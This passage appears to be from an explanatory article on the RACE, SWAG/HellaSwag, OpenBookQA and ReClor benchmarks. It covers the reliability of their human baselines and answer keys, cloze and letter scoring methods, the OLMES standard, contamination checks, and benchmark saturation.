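If workers guessed blindly, with *p* = 25%, their accuracy on the surviving questions would still be 81%, and subtracting three points would give a "conservative" estimate of 78%. The bias is much smaller for easy questions. If all questions are equally hard, an observed rate of 94.7% corresponds to a *p* of about 93.3%, and the development set's 92.3% to about 88.9%. If some questions are harder than others, the true averages are lower still.

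So the inequality does not guarantee what the researchers claimed, although the three points they subtracted for another reason happen to cover most of the bias. In a better check, they drew 100 questions from each of the three sets and collected five new answers to each. Workers got 88.6% right on the training questions, 90.2% on the development questions and 91.6% on the test questions. Nobody had used these answers to select anything, so the best estimate of human accuracy is about 90%.

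That figure is the accuracy of one person working alone, whereas PaLM's best result of 94.4% came from a majority vote over many attempts by the model. The rule for keeping questions guarantees that a majority vote of the original five workers would score 100%.

### How far off the human scores could be

A score from a small sample of questions is uncertain, because another sample might have been easier or harder. If people get a share *p* of *n* questions right, about 95% of such samples fall within

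1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

of the true value. For 88% on 100 questions this is 6.4 points, and for 63% it is 9.5 points.

| Human score | Questions | Answers per question | Score | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE, crowd workers | 500 | 2 | 73.3% | 69% to 77% |
| SWAG, majority vote | 100 | 5 | 88% | 82% to 94% |
| OpenBookQA, test-set retest | 100 | 5 | 91.6% | 86% to 97% |
| ReClor, graduate students | 100 | 1 | 63.0% | 54% to 72% |
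| ReClor, EASY questions | 42 | 1 | 57.1% | 42% to 72% |
| ReClor, HARD questions | 58 | 1 | 67.2% | 55% to 79% |

The ranges count each question once, however many people answered it, so they are somewhat too wide for RACE and OpenBookQA. They leave out a further source of error, which is that ten students or five workers may not be typical. (The numbers of EASY and HARD questions follow from the percentages, since only 24 right out of 42 and 39 out of 58 fit both scores and the total.)

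BERT's 86.3% on SWAG is well inside the human range. It may have been anywhere from eight points behind a panel of five people to almost five points ahead of that panel, so "as good as people" was a reasonable summary, and a more precise comparison wasn't possible.

On ReClor, Yu and colleagues wrote that RoBERTa-large, which scored 65.1% after training on RACE, did better than the graduate students. Its lead was 2.1 points, or about two questions in the students' sample of 100. LReasoner's 76.1% is above the whole range for the students' score, so Microsoft's announcement that it had passed people holds for graduate students like these. LReasoner's 0.3-point lead on the HARD questions is too small to be meaningful, because the students' own score there could be off by 12 points. GPT-4's 87.2% is clearly above the students' score. The students did better on HARD than on EASY questions, but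 that difference could also be due to chance, as Yu and colleagues acknowledged.

Researchers could have reduced this uncertainty with little extra work by reporting the models' scores on the same 100 questions that people had answered, so that both scores covered the same easy and hard items.

### Testing RACE's questions on new readers

In *STARC*, Berzak, Malmaud and Levy (2020) took 648 questions from RACE's test set, half from each school level, and ran three experiments on the crowdsourcing site Prolific. In one, people read the passage and answered the question. In another, they answered without the passage. In the third, they saw everything and judged whether the question had one right answer, several or none. Three people did each task for each question, after passing two practice items.

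All three judges agreed that 18.3% of the questions had no single right answer, with 8.0% for middle-school questions and 22.5% for high-school ones. Sampling error of about three points cannot explain the gap between 18.3% and the 5.5% that Lai and colleagues had found. The unanimity rule makes the estimate conservative, because a question that only two judges rejected still counts as sound. On the other hand, three hurried readers can easily miss the same inference, so the judges may have rejected some sound questions.

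The researchers used these judgments to calculate a new ceiling, which estimates the score of a perfect reader who guesses among the defensible options. A sound question counts as one point. A faulty one counts as one divided by the average number of options the judges accepted, and a judge who found no right answer counts as having accepted all four. For example, if two judges accept two options each and the third accepts none, the average is 8/3 and the question is worth 0.375 points. The ceiling for RACE was 88.8%.

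To check the estimate with more attentive readers, Berzak and colleagues tested 12 students in a laboratory. Each answered 36 questions, half of them from RACE. They scored 84.7% on RACE, about ten points more than the Prolific workers, so much of the crowd workers' shortfall was probably due to carelessness. BERT-large's 72.0% was therefore almost 13 points below the score of attentive readers, though it was close to the 73.3% scored by Mechanical Turk workers.

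### OneStopQA

Berzak and colleagues also wrote their own test, OneStopQA, to show that better questions were possible. It has 486 questions on 30 Guardian articles, which editors had already rewritten at three levels of difficulty for learners of English. Every question follows the same plan:

- Option A is right, and usually avoids the passage's own wording.
- Option B is a plausible misreading of the sentences that contain the answer.
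- Option C draws on a different part of the passage.
- Option D sounds plausible but has no support in the passage.

One paragraph reports that Bolivia has won an exemption from the 1961 Convention on Drugs to let its indigenous people chew coca leaves. The question asks what the Convention was for, and the right answer is to regulate international drugs policy. The wrong options are to discuss whether the indigenous people should be allowed to chew the leaves (B), to discuss the legal status of Bolivia's constitution, which the paragraph mentions later (C), and to negotiate the extradition of drug traffickers (D).

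Two people drafted and revised the questions, and 96 others tried out each article, guessing the answers before reading each paragraph and answering again afterwards. The researchers reviewed any question that more than 60% guessed correctly, that fewer than half got right after reading, or that had a wrong option chosen by more than 30%.

| | RACE | OneStopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with no single right answer | 18.3% | 3.4% |
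| Estimated ceiling | 88.8% | 97.9% |
| Students in the laboratory | 84.7% | 95.3% |
| Prolific workers | 74.8% | 80.7% |
| Prolific workers without the passage | 39.3% | 31.9% |
| RoBERTa-large | 82.9% | 86.0% |
| RoBERTa-large without the passage | 47.1% | 37.2% |

On RACE, RoBERTa scored within two points of attentive students tested in a laboratory. On OneStopQA, it scored higher than it had on RACE but was nine points behind the students. Faulty questions had lowered the students' scores on RACE, which made the model look closer to them than it was.

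OneStopQA was weaker than RACE at preventing models from answering without the question. Given only the passage and options, RoBERTa scored 68.8% on OneStopQA and 60.8% on RACE. The right option in OneStopQA is always true according to the passage, and many distractors are not, so a model can often pick the right one without seeing the question.

People and RoBERTa apparently guessed in different ways. Both guessed correctly on 18% of the RACE questions, close to the 18.5% (47.1% × 39.3%) expected if their successes were unrelated. The clues RoBERTa learned from RACE's training questions were evidently not ones that people notice.

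Several later models scored above the 88.8% ceiling, with the best ensemble reaching 91.4%. They could do this without reading better than people, because the ceiling is an estimate with an error of a few points and assumes that test-takers guess at random between defensible options. A model fine-tuned on 87,866 RACE questions can learn which of two defensible options a teacher is more likely to have had in mind. Above about 89%, a higher score may reflect better prediction of the answer key as much as better reading.

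### Two more checks on the high-school questions

If faulty questions were the main obstacle, people should do very well once those questions are removed. *PALRACE* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) provides a test of this. Two graduate students of English literature picked 800 questions from RACE's high-school test set, corrected typing errors, and confirmed that each key was right and that the answer was not easy to guess without the passage. For each question, 25 Chinese university students with good English exam scores then read the passage and answered.

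The readers averaged about 78%, ranging from 71% on inference questions to 80% on questions about causes. RoBERTa-large scored 88.75% and beat them on all six question types. Berzak and colleagues concluded that people fall short of 100% on RACE mainly because of poor questions. That may be true of the students in their laboratory, but not of these readers, who are closer to the people teachers wrote the exams for. The selection was not random, however, and over a third of the questions ask about a passage's theme, title or purpose, which fine-tuned models answer especially well.

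In *EMBRACE*, Zyrianova, Kalpakchi and Boye (2023) graded 3,424 questions from the high-school test set, along with their passages, for mild, moderate and severe problems. Zyrianova, who has taught English as a foreign language, did most of the marking. Only 200 questions had no problems at all, and 1,326 had no severe problems.

Those totals make the errors look more serious than they are. The severe category includes spelling and grammar mistakes and missing spaces between words, and most of the problems were in the passages. One bad misprint in a passage counts against all its questions, though it would seldom lead a reader to choose a wrong option. The main problem for the answer key is that 283 questions (8.3%) have more than one option that fits. In another 41, the options conflict with the passage.

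Lai and colleagues found that about 6% of the high-school questions lack a single right answer, Zyrianova and colleagues found roughly 9%, and the Prolific judges found 22.5%. The highest estimate is probably too high, because an experienced teacher will see a justification for some keys that a crowd worker misses. The lowest comes from the people who built the dataset, and both later checks found a higher rate. The true share is probably between 10% and 20%.

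The audit also found that the evidence for option A tends to be in the first third of the passage and the evidence for option D near the end, presumably because teachers wrote options as they read. A model could exploit this pattern. But fewer than 100 of the 1,181 questions that the researchers graded for difficulty could be answered by finding the same words or a close synonym in the passage. That supports the original claim that RACE demands inference, at least for its better questions.

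### The keys of the other three tests

OpenBookQA's key had the strongest check of the four, since five workers reviewed every question. SWAG's had one of the weakest, since a single worker approved most of its keys. In SWAG's trial set, workers called the real ending unlikely 19% of the time. Two workers agreed only 79% of the time on whether an ending belonged in the top two, so requiring a second worker's approval would have removed many questions. Still, wrong keys seem rare, because workers agreed with the key 94% of the time even on questions that the best early model had missed. Chizhov and colleagues found that wrong keys are also rare in HellaSwag.

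Yu and colleagues set ReClor's ceiling at 100%, reasoning that the dataset has no ambiguous questions. They inferred this from the quality of the exams and did not measure it.

Recent models offer an indirect check on the answer keys. A model that has not trained on a test's questions cannot have learned the habits of the people who wrote its key, so when the two agree, the key is usually right. QwQ-32B matched ReClor's key on 93.8% of the development questions, and Qwen 2.5 72B matched OpenBookQA's on 96%. Faulty questions in RACE were worth about 0.39 points each on Berzak and colleagues' scale, so a perfect reader would miss about six in ten of them. If the same rate applies here, and every miss was on a faulty question, at most a tenth of ReClor's questions and 7% of OpenBookQA's are faulty. This reasoning fails if the models saw the answers in pre-training.

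*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used language models to check 12 multiple-choice tests, including OpenBookQA and HellaSwag, for questions that appear on the web, options that give away the answer, and breaches of 19 rules that educators use when writing exams. Crowdsourced and machine-written tests had more faults than real exams, and every HellaSwag question broke at least two rules. The models being tested scored lower on questions with several writing errors, and removing flawed questions changed their ranking more than removing questions at random.

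A question can break a writing rule and still have a correct key. The rules forbid vague words such as "mostly" and the option "none of the above", and they require numerical options to be in order. The automatic judgments are also rough. On the writing rules, GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator in 81% of cases, while always reporting no fault would have produced 74% agreement.

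## Why did much larger models at first score lower?

In 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, about 1,500 times as many as the original GPT. GPT-3 scored 46.8% on RACE's high-school questions, while GPT had scored 57.4% two years earlier. GPT had been fine-tuned on RACE, but OpenAI tested GPT-3 few-shot, with solved examples in the prompt (as many as 100 for OpenBookQA) and no fine-tuning.

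*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, gives its scores beside the best fine-tuned results of the time:

| Test | GPT-3, zero-shot | GPT-3, few-shot | Best fine-tuned system | Gap, few-shot to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 78.9% | 79.3% | 85.6% | 6.3 points |
| OpenBookQA | 57.6% | 65.4% | 87.2% | 21.8 points |
| RACE-M | 58.4% | 58.1% | 93.1% | 35.0 points |
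| RACE-H | 45.5% | 46.8% | 90.0% | 43.2 points |

The record holders on RACE and OpenBookQA, the Megatron-BERT ensemble and UnifiedQA, used models of 11 billion parameters or fewer.

The gap also differed greatly from test to test. GPT-3 came close to the record on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most likely continuation of a text. GPT-3 had learned to predict continuations in pre-training. Researchers first have to turn an exam question into a text to continue, and the way they did this lowered GPT-3's score by many points.

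### Cloze scoring

GPT-3's prompt for a RACE question contained the passage, some other questions about it with their answers, and the question itself followed by "A:", but not the options. One passage is about suitable topics of conversation with business contacts abroad, and the question asks what the author considers politics and religion to be. The options are "taboo" (the right answer), "cheerful topics", "rude topics" and "topics that can never be talked about". A pupil can see that the first and last are close in meaning and look for the difference, but GPT-3 had to score each option without the others in its prompt.

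This method is *cloze scoring*, after the cloze test, in which pupils fill gaps in a text:

1. End the prompt where the answer should begin.
2. Add one option, and read off the probability that the model gives to each of its *tokens* (words or word fragments), given everything before it.
3. Multiply these probabilities to get the probability of the whole option.
4. Do the same for the other options, starting from the same prompt each time, and choose the most probable.

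Step 3 favours short options, because each extra token multiplies the score by a number below 1. If each token has a probability of 50%, an option of two tokens gets 25% and an option of six gets 1.6%. The usual remedy is to average over the option's length. OpenAI averaged the logarithms of the token probabilities on most tests, and Meta's *LLaMA* (2023) divided by the number of characters.

The other fault is that the right option can lose probability to another wording of the same answer. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Surface Form Competition* with a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The options are "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". Only "whirlpool bath" makes sense, but a language model gives more probability to "bathtub", which is not on the list. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 100%,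 so a high probability for "bathtub" leaves less for "whirlpool bath", and a wrong option can score higher. Similarly, GPT-3 ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" higher if the right option is written "U.S. of A."

The remedy is to divide an option's probability by the probability it would have without the question:

score = *P*(option | question) / *P*(option | "Answer:")

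A rare phrase has a low probability both after the question and after "Answer:" alone, so dividing the first probability by the second cancels the rarity and shows how much more likely the question makes the phrase. OpenAI used this formula for RACE and OpenBookQA because it gave better results on development questions. Holtzman and colleagues replaced "Answer:" with a short phrase suited to each test.

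### One question, three answers

One OpenBookQA question is "Organisms require energy in order to do what?", and the right option is "mature and develop". The probabilities below are invented, and each word counts as one token. The average probability per token is the *n*th root of the option's probability, where *n* is the number of tokens. It ranks the options in the same order as the average log probability per token.

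| Option | Tokens | Probability after the question | Average per token | Probability after "Answer:" alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| absorb light | 2 | 1.00% | 10.0% | 0.20% | 5 |
| take in nutrients | 3 | 0.80% | 20.0% | 0.20% | 4 |
| mature and develop | 3 | 0.20% | 12.6% | 0.01% | 20 |
| rest soundly | 2 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 0.01% | 1 |

The raw probabilities favour "absorb light", which is short. Averaging per token favours "take in nutrients". Dividing gives the right answer, because the question makes "mature and develop" 20 times as likely and no other option more than 5 times. (Taking in nutrients also costs an organism energy, so a careful person might hesitate too, and would settle the matter by comparing the options.)

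On real questions the choice of formula can matter more than the choice of model. Holtzman and colleagues ran GPT-3 zero-shot with each one, and also had it choose options with no question or passage at all:

| Test | No question or passage | Raw probability | Per token | Divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 10.6% | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| RACE-M | 22.5% | 55.7% | 56.4% | 55.7% |
| RACE-H | 22.2% | 42.4% | 43.3% | 43.7% |
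| HellaSwag | 43.5% | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

The first column of scores largely explains the others. On OpenBookQA, the option that GPT-3 rated most probable on its own was right far less often than chance, so the right options must tend to be longer or rarer phrases than the distractors. This bias lowers the raw score, and dividing corrects for it. On RACE, the options' own probabilities were barely related to which option was right, so there was little to correct. On HellaSwag, the ending that was most probable on its own was right 43.5% of the time, and dividing discards that information. Holtzman and colleagues say this is because many of HellaSwag's wrong endings are on topic but strange in themselves, which Chizhov and colleagues also later found.

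It is less certain that competition between wordings causes most of the errors. Holtzman and colleagues tested this on COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects. Asked why a bar closed, GPT-3 gave "it was 3:30AM" a probability about 50 times lower than "it was 3 AM", although both are good answers. They then reversed the sentences, so that the model scored the same words, "the bar closed", after each option, and both options scored equally well.

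If competition were the main problem, reversing should also have raised accuracy with raw probabilities. It raised accuracy for four of the eight model sizes, lowered it for three, and left one unchanged. The largest GPT-3 fell from 85.2% to 83.6%. The researchers point out that "so" and "because" are not perfect opposites, which may have lowered accuracy by a few points, but the result only weakly supports their claim that competition is the main cause.

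*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that competition can change the model's choice only if the strings outside the list hold more probability than the difference between the two leading options. If those options have 50% and 30%, and everything outside the list has 15%, the second option would still trail the first even if all 15% were added to it.

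### Putting the options in the prompt

Correcting the probabilities added only about a point on RACE-H, where GPT-3's gap was widest. Two models from Google's DeepMind, Gopher and Chinchilla, did far better there without fine-tuning. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which introduced Gopher, compared several prompts for RACE, some of which listed the options. Chinchilla, introduced in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), was a quarter of Gopher's size but was trained on much more text.

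| Model | Parameters | Options in the prompt | RACE-M | RACE-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, few-shot | 175 billion | No | 58.1% | 46.8% |
| LLaMA, zero-shot | 13 billion | No | 61.6% | 47.2% |
| Gopher, few-shot | 280 billion | Yes | 75.1% | 71.6% |
| Chinchilla, few-shot | 70 billion | Yes | 86.8% | 82.3% |

Megatron-Turing, a model with 530 billion parameters, scored 47.9% on RACE-H. According to the Chinchilla paper, this model and GPT-3 used a different prompt format, so their results are not comparable with DeepMind's. Three models with 13 billion to 530 billion parameters scored within about a point of each other, while the two models whose prompts included the answer options scored at least 23 points higher. Ok and Lee's small open-weight models, whose prompts also included the options, fit this pattern, averaging 69.5%.

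Later papers still cite the low scores. *Would I Lie To You?* (2024) lists LLaMA's 51.4% on the whole of RACE beside the original fine-tuned GPT's 59.0%. A reader who missed the difference in method could conclude that GPT was better at reading comprehension, despite having less than a hundredth of LLaMA's parameters.

### Letter scoring

When the prompt lists the options, researchers don't need to score the text of each one. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) gives an example prompt that states that corn is yellow, then asks what colour corn is. The prompt lists yellow, grey, blue and pink as options A to D and ends with "The correct answer is:". The model gives a probability to every token that could come next, and the researcher takes the most probable of the four letters as the answer.

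When the prompt lists the options and the model answers with a letter, each option is scored as a single token, so its length does not matter and synonyms outside the list no longer compete with it. The model can also compare the options and handle "none of the above", which makes no sense as a continuation when the other options are missing.

But a model that answers with a letter has to find the answer and then connect it to its letter. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) called the second skill *symbol binding* and found that models differed greatly in it. Codex, OpenAI's model for computer code, was good at it and was generally much more accurate with letter prompts than with cloze prompts. The paper concluded that earlier tests had underestimated language models. According to *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), models choose an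 answer first and attach the letter in a separate, later stage.

A model without this skill can know the answer and still score at chance. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, tested 15 models both ways, each with five solved examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning. These are some of their OpenBookQA scores, with the cloze probabilities divided as above:

| Model | Cloze scoring | Letter scoring |
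|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 40.4% | 26.0% |
| Falcon, 7 billion | 55.2% | 27.8% |
| OLMo, 7 billion, first version | 55.8% | 27.0% |
| OLMo, 7 billion, April 2024 version | 59.8% | 68.6% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 57.8% | 54.8% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 56.2% | 77.2% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 69.0% | 93.4% |

The two versions of OLMo are the same size, but between them the cloze score rose by 4 points and the letter score by more than 41, so binding depends on training as well as on size. Gu and colleagues also followed the newer OLMo through its pre-training on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge. Its letter score stayed at chance level until it had processed about 400 billion tokens, and later overtook its cloze score. GPT-3's entire pre-training used 300 billion tokens, though GPT-3 is 25 times larger than OLMo and may need fewer.

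The table also shows why cloze scores can mislead about strong models. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters has a slightly lower cloze score on elementary science than Llama 2 with 7 billion, but it is hard to believe that it is worse at the subject. HellaSwag is an exception, since its options are continuations of a text. On that benchmark, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters scored about the same with cloze (89.5%) as with letters (89.1%).

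### The order of the options

Gu and colleagues note that weaker models in particular can strongly prefer one answer letter, such as B. On a test with a balanced key, a model that always answers B scores about 25%, the same as random guessing, even if it could identify some of the right answers. With an unbalanced key, like the one in OpenBookQA's first draft, always choosing the most common letter would score higher.

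Researchers can cancel a model's preference for certain letters by asking each question four times, rotating the options so that every option appears once beside each letter, and adding up each option's probabilities. Gu and colleagues considered this but decided the gain in reliability was not worth four times the computing. Cloze scoring avoids the problem because the model never sees the options listed together.

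Another approach is to train the preference away. *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors* (2024) adds a penalty for wrong letters during fine-tuning, and the penalty shrinks as the model becomes confident of the right one. It also uses examples that pair a letter with the wrong option to teach the model what to avoid.

Even the space before a letter can matter. Many models have one token for "A" at the start of a line and another for "A" after a space, so the letter in the list and the letter in the answer may be different tokens. Gu and colleagues put a space before every letter in the list so that the tokens would match.

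### The OLMES standard

Published scores for the same model can differ widely depending on how the evaluation is set up. Gu and colleagues found OpenBookQA scores for the 7-billion-parameter Falcon ranging from 26.0% with answer letters to 53.0% with cloze scoring, and got 55.2% themselves. On ARC, a set of school science questions, Meta reported 78.6% for the smaller Llama 3 using letters, while a public leaderboard reported 60.2% using cloze scoring. Both scores were labelled "25-shot ARC-Challenge".

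OLMES fixes all of these choices for ten tests, including HellaSwag and OpenBookQA but not RACE. It sets the wording of the prompt, the five solved examples and the correction for cloze scoring. The correction is division for OpenBookQA and the average per character for HellaSwag. These corrections worked best for all 15 models. OLMES tests each model both ways and counts the better score. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a later OLMo, follows the same rule.

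Small changes to the prompt hardly affect the results. When Gu and colleagues reworded it and replaced three of the five examples, the OpenBookQA scores of five models changed by less than 3 points.

Taking the better of a model's letter and cloze scores is fair to weak models, which would otherwise seem to know nothing. But it can mean comparing two models by different methods. Under OLMES, the smaller Llama 3 leads the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 by 19 points on OpenBookQA, but Llama 3 is scored with letters and Llama 2 with cloze. Some of that lead comes from skill at answering with letters, which is useful but isn't knowledge of science.

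### How much of the gap came from the scoring

For RACE-H, the published scores allow a rough division of the 43 points between GPT-3 and the fine-tuned record:

| Step | Gain in points | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (46.8%) to Gopher (71.6%) | 24.8 | Options in the prompt, and a larger model |
| Gopher to Chinchilla (82.3%) | 10.7 | More pre-training text |
| Chinchilla to the Megatron-BERT ensemble (90.0%) | 7.7 | Fine-tuning on RACE, and combining five models |

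By this count, up to about half of the gap came from how researchers prompted the models, and less than a fifth required RACE's own training questions to close. The first row overstates the effect of the prompt, because Gopher was also the larger model.

OpenAI might not have gained 25 points in 2020 by listing the options, because GPT-3 probably lacked the skill of answering by letter. According to Gu and colleagues, HELM, a Stanford comparison of many models that included GPT-3, found only one model, from Anthropic, that could take full advantage of letters. Fine-tuning would have been one way to teach GPT-3 the skill.

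Fine-tuning also corrects the basic weakness of GPT-3's cloze scoring, which measured how likely an option's words were rather than whether the option was right. BERT and the original GPT scored each option separately too, but fine-tuning had taught them to score whether it was right. Separate scoring alone therefore cannot explain GPT-3's low scores. *Would I Lie To You?* offers some support for this explanation. After fine-tuning and further training on which answers people should prefer, its 551-million-parameter model scored 61.6% on RACE, 10 points more than the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA.

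On OpenBookQA, the scoring method could account for the whole gap between GPT-3 and UnifiedQA. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters got 69.0% with GPT-3's cloze scoring, less than 4 points more than GPT-3. When it answered by letter instead, it got 93.4%, which is above the 2020 record for fine-tuned models. That difference of 24 points is slightly more than the 22 points between GPT-3 and UnifiedQA. These scores don't show whether GPT-3 knew as much elementary science as Llama 3, because cloze scoring would have hidden much of any difference.

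## What does a high score on these tests mean now?

In June 2026, the newest large models scored above 90% on RACE but about 50% on OpenBookQA, lower than GPT-3's OpenBookQA score six years earlier. Both results are from one table in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a 550-billion-parameter model. NVIDIA compares it with four other open-weight models: DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. All five are *base models*, which have been pre-trained but not yet trained to follow instructions or hold a conversation.

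| Test | Prompt | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | No solved examples | 92.0% (Kimi K2) | 93.3% (Mistral Large 3) |
| HellaSwag | Ten solved examples | 88.9% (Mistral Large 3) | 90.9% (Kimi K2) |
| OpenBookQA | No solved examples | 48.2% (DeepSeek V3.2) | 51.4% (Mistral Large 3) |

NVIDIA's OpenBookQA figure is not evidence that these models know less elementary science than GPT-3. It comes from cloze scoring corrected only for the length of the options, a correction that suits this test less well than the one OpenAI used. Qwen 2.5 72B, which is older and smaller than any of the five, scored 96% when its prompt listed the options.

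Small and large models score about the same in NVIDIA's format. Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang (2024), in *Hermes 3 Technical Report*, used it to test three versions of their model. The version with 8 billion parameters scored 47.8% and the one with 405 billion scored 48.8%, a difference of five questions out of 500. The models of 2026 still score in the same range.

The RACE scores probably come from prompts that list the options, because cloze scoring kept models of up to 530 billion parameters below 50% on the high-school questions. The scores are higher than the best fine-tuned ensemble's 91.4%, which was already above the ceiling Berzak and colleagues had estimated.

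The newest ReClor score is 93.8%, which QwQ-32B got on the development questions in 2025 without being shown any solved examples. SWAG has no comparable recent score because laboratories now report HellaSwag instead.

Websites that collect scores are a poor guide here. An unrelated code-generation benchmark is also called RACE, which adds to the confusion. LLM Reference tracks the right dataset but lists only six models. It shows a "trend" of −49.57 points between June and November 2026, which is the difference between the 88.9% score of one NVIDIA model added in June and the average score of five older, mostly much smaller models added in November. One of those five scores covers only the high-school questions.

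### Why the largest laboratories stopped reporting them

Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, collected the scores that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published for their models, mostly in 2024 and 2025. The scores covered 52 benchmarks. Once a company's models did well on a benchmark, its later announcements tended to mention it less often or drop it. After 2023, the three companies added many tests of mathematics, programming and tool use, but no new tests of reading comprehension or common sense. Deveci and Ataman say that none of the three had used ReClor.

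A benchmark counted as solved when a model from any of the three companies reached 80%. By that rule 27 were solved and 25 were not, and all but two of the unsolved ones dated from 2024 or 2025. The threshold is crude, since HellaSwag went on separating strong models for three years after RoBERTa passed 80% on it in July 2019. But the pattern is clear enough, and NVIDIA's report fits it. NVIDIA uses RACE, HellaSwag and OpenBookQA to check the base model, and compares the finished assistant with its rivals on tasks such as repairing software and using tools.

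### Questions that were already public

A current model may have met any of the four tests in pre-training, though some are more exposed than others.

RACE's exams were on free public websites before Lai and colleagues collected them. One site showed its answer keys only as images, which a program that gathers text from the web would miss, but the dataset gives every answer as plain text. Yu and colleagues kept ReClor's test answers secret, but that doesn't hide any answer key already posted with the original exam. They also shuffled the options and deleted one, so a model would gain nothing from remembering only the letter of the original answer, but it would gain from remembering the wording.

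In SWAG, the right ending is usually the next caption in a published collection. In the WikiHow part of HellaSwag, it is the next lines of a public article, so if a model was trained on that article, its training data included the right ending and none of the wrong ones. OpenBookQA was at first the least likely to appear in training data, since crowd workers wrote its questions from scratch, but its questions and answers have been available for download since 2018.

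Developers have also deliberately trained models on the benchmarks' training questions. UnifiedQA was trained on RACE and OpenBookQA in 2020. In 2021 Google trained FLAN on dozens of datasets rewritten as instructions, including OpenBookQA and HellaSwag, and an enlarged version of T0, a similar model from a large research collaboration, was also trained on RACE.

NVIDIA now does something similar during pre-training. It took training questions, but not test questions, from many public datasets in fields including reading comprehension, commonsense and logical reasoning, and generated new questions of the same kind from them. To measure the effect, NVIDIA continued training an earlier model on 100 billion tokens that included this material. The model's average on commonsense tests rose from 72.9% to 74.5%, and its score on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, rose from 30.8% to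 41.9%.

"Zero-shot" no longer means what it did for GPT-3, which had probably seen few questions in the style of RACE when it scored 45.5% on the high-school part without examples. A model of 2026 may have practised on a great many before anyone tests it, so its preparation is somewhere between GPT-3's and that of a fine-tuned model. Such practice is not contamination in the usual sense, since the test questions stayed out of the training data.

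### Searching for shared word sequences

OpenAI made the best-known early check for contamination when it introduced GPT-3. The method looks for runs of words that a test shares with the pre-training text:

1. For each test, choose a run length *N* based on the length of its shorter questions, but never below 8 words or above 13.
2. Ignore capitals, punctuation and spacing.
3. Flag every test item that has a run of *N* words in common with the pre-training text.
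4. Score the model again on the unflagged, "clean" items, and compare the result with its score on the whole test.

In most cases the two scores hardly differed, and OpenAI concluded that either the method had flagged far too much or contamination had little effect.

The method does flag too much. A RACE high-school passage of 353 words contains 341 runs of 13 consecutive words, and one match is enough to flag it. If the teacher had copied the passage from a magazine, the check would flag it even if the questions had never been online. The method flagged more than nine in ten items in SQuAD, whose passages come from Wikipedia articles, but in the cases that OpenAI's researchers inspected, the training text contained only the article, not the questions and answers.

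Comparing clean items with the whole test also understates the difference between clean and flagged items. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the check flags 40% of a test, and that the model scores 60% overall and 58% on the clean items. It must then have scored 63% on the flagged items, so the real gap is five points, not two. Even that gap would be hard to interpret, because flagged questions may be easier. The check also misses any question that someone has reworded or translated.

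Later audits have not settled whether high scores on these tests come mainly from ability or from contamination. *BenchMarker* searched the web for questions from several benchmarks, including OpenBookQA and HellaSwag, but finding a question online does not prove that a model learned the answer there. Chizhov and colleagues thought that badly made wrong endings explained more of the HellaSwag results than memorization did. Outsiders can seldom inspect a model's training text, although NVIDIA has released data that would allow it. Deveci and Ataman write that the main source of high scores is "generally unknown".

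### Altering the questions

Researchers can also change a question and see whether the model still gets it right, a test that doesn't require access to the training data. ReClor-plus, from 2023, changes ReClor's questions in three ways. One version shuffles the options, another replaces the right answer with a statement that none of the other options is correct, and the third does both. Language models that had done well on the original questions did much worse on these.

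Shuffling the answer options is the cleaner test because it doesn't make the questions any harder for a person. A drop in the score therefore has to come from a fault in the model, which may have memorised the position of the answer or be biased towards certain letters.

The results of the replacement are harder to interpret. One ReClor question, about headlights, asks for the statement that *best* resolves the conflict between two facts. Once the right answer, about careful drivers, is removed, the best statement left may be the one about poor visibility by day, which explains part of the puzzle. The reader of the original question only has to compare the statements, but the reader of the altered one has to decide whether a partial explanation is good enough to count, and a careful reader could hesitate. The new option is also unlike any in the models' fine-tuning data, which had been enough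 to mislead them on RACE. Adding altered questions to the training data improved scores on both the original and altered versions, so at least part of the drop came from unfamiliarity. The experiment shows that the models' skill was narrow, but it is much weaker evidence that they had memorised ReClor.

### When a lead stops meaning anything

Even an uncontaminated test stops being useful for comparing models when the best ones all score near the top. This saturation is clearest on OpenBookQA, which has 500 test questions. For a model with a true accuracy of 95%, the standard error of the score (the typical error due to luck) is about one point, so two such models will often score a point or two apart.

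Comparing the models question by question is more precise than comparing their totals, because both answer the same questions. Suppose one model scores 95% and the other 96% on a 500-question test. The first misses 25 questions and the second misses 20, and they have 15 misses in common. They then differ on only 15 questions, with the second model right on 10 and the first right on 5. A fair coin would come up heads at least 10 times in 15 tosses about 15% of the time, so the lead could easily be luck. If researchers compared only the totals, they would need more than 3,000 questions to tell 95% from 96% with some confidence.

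RACE and HellaSwag have enough questions to rank models, but many of the remaining errors are on questions with more than one defensible answer, which makes them a poor basis for a ranking. In NVIDIA's table, Mistral Large 3 comes first on RACE and last on HellaSwag, and Kimi K2 does the reverse. The five models' scores span 1.3 points on RACE and 2.0 on HellaSwag. NVIDIA's practice questions had raised the commonsense average by 1.6 points, so differences in training material could account for much of a gap this size.

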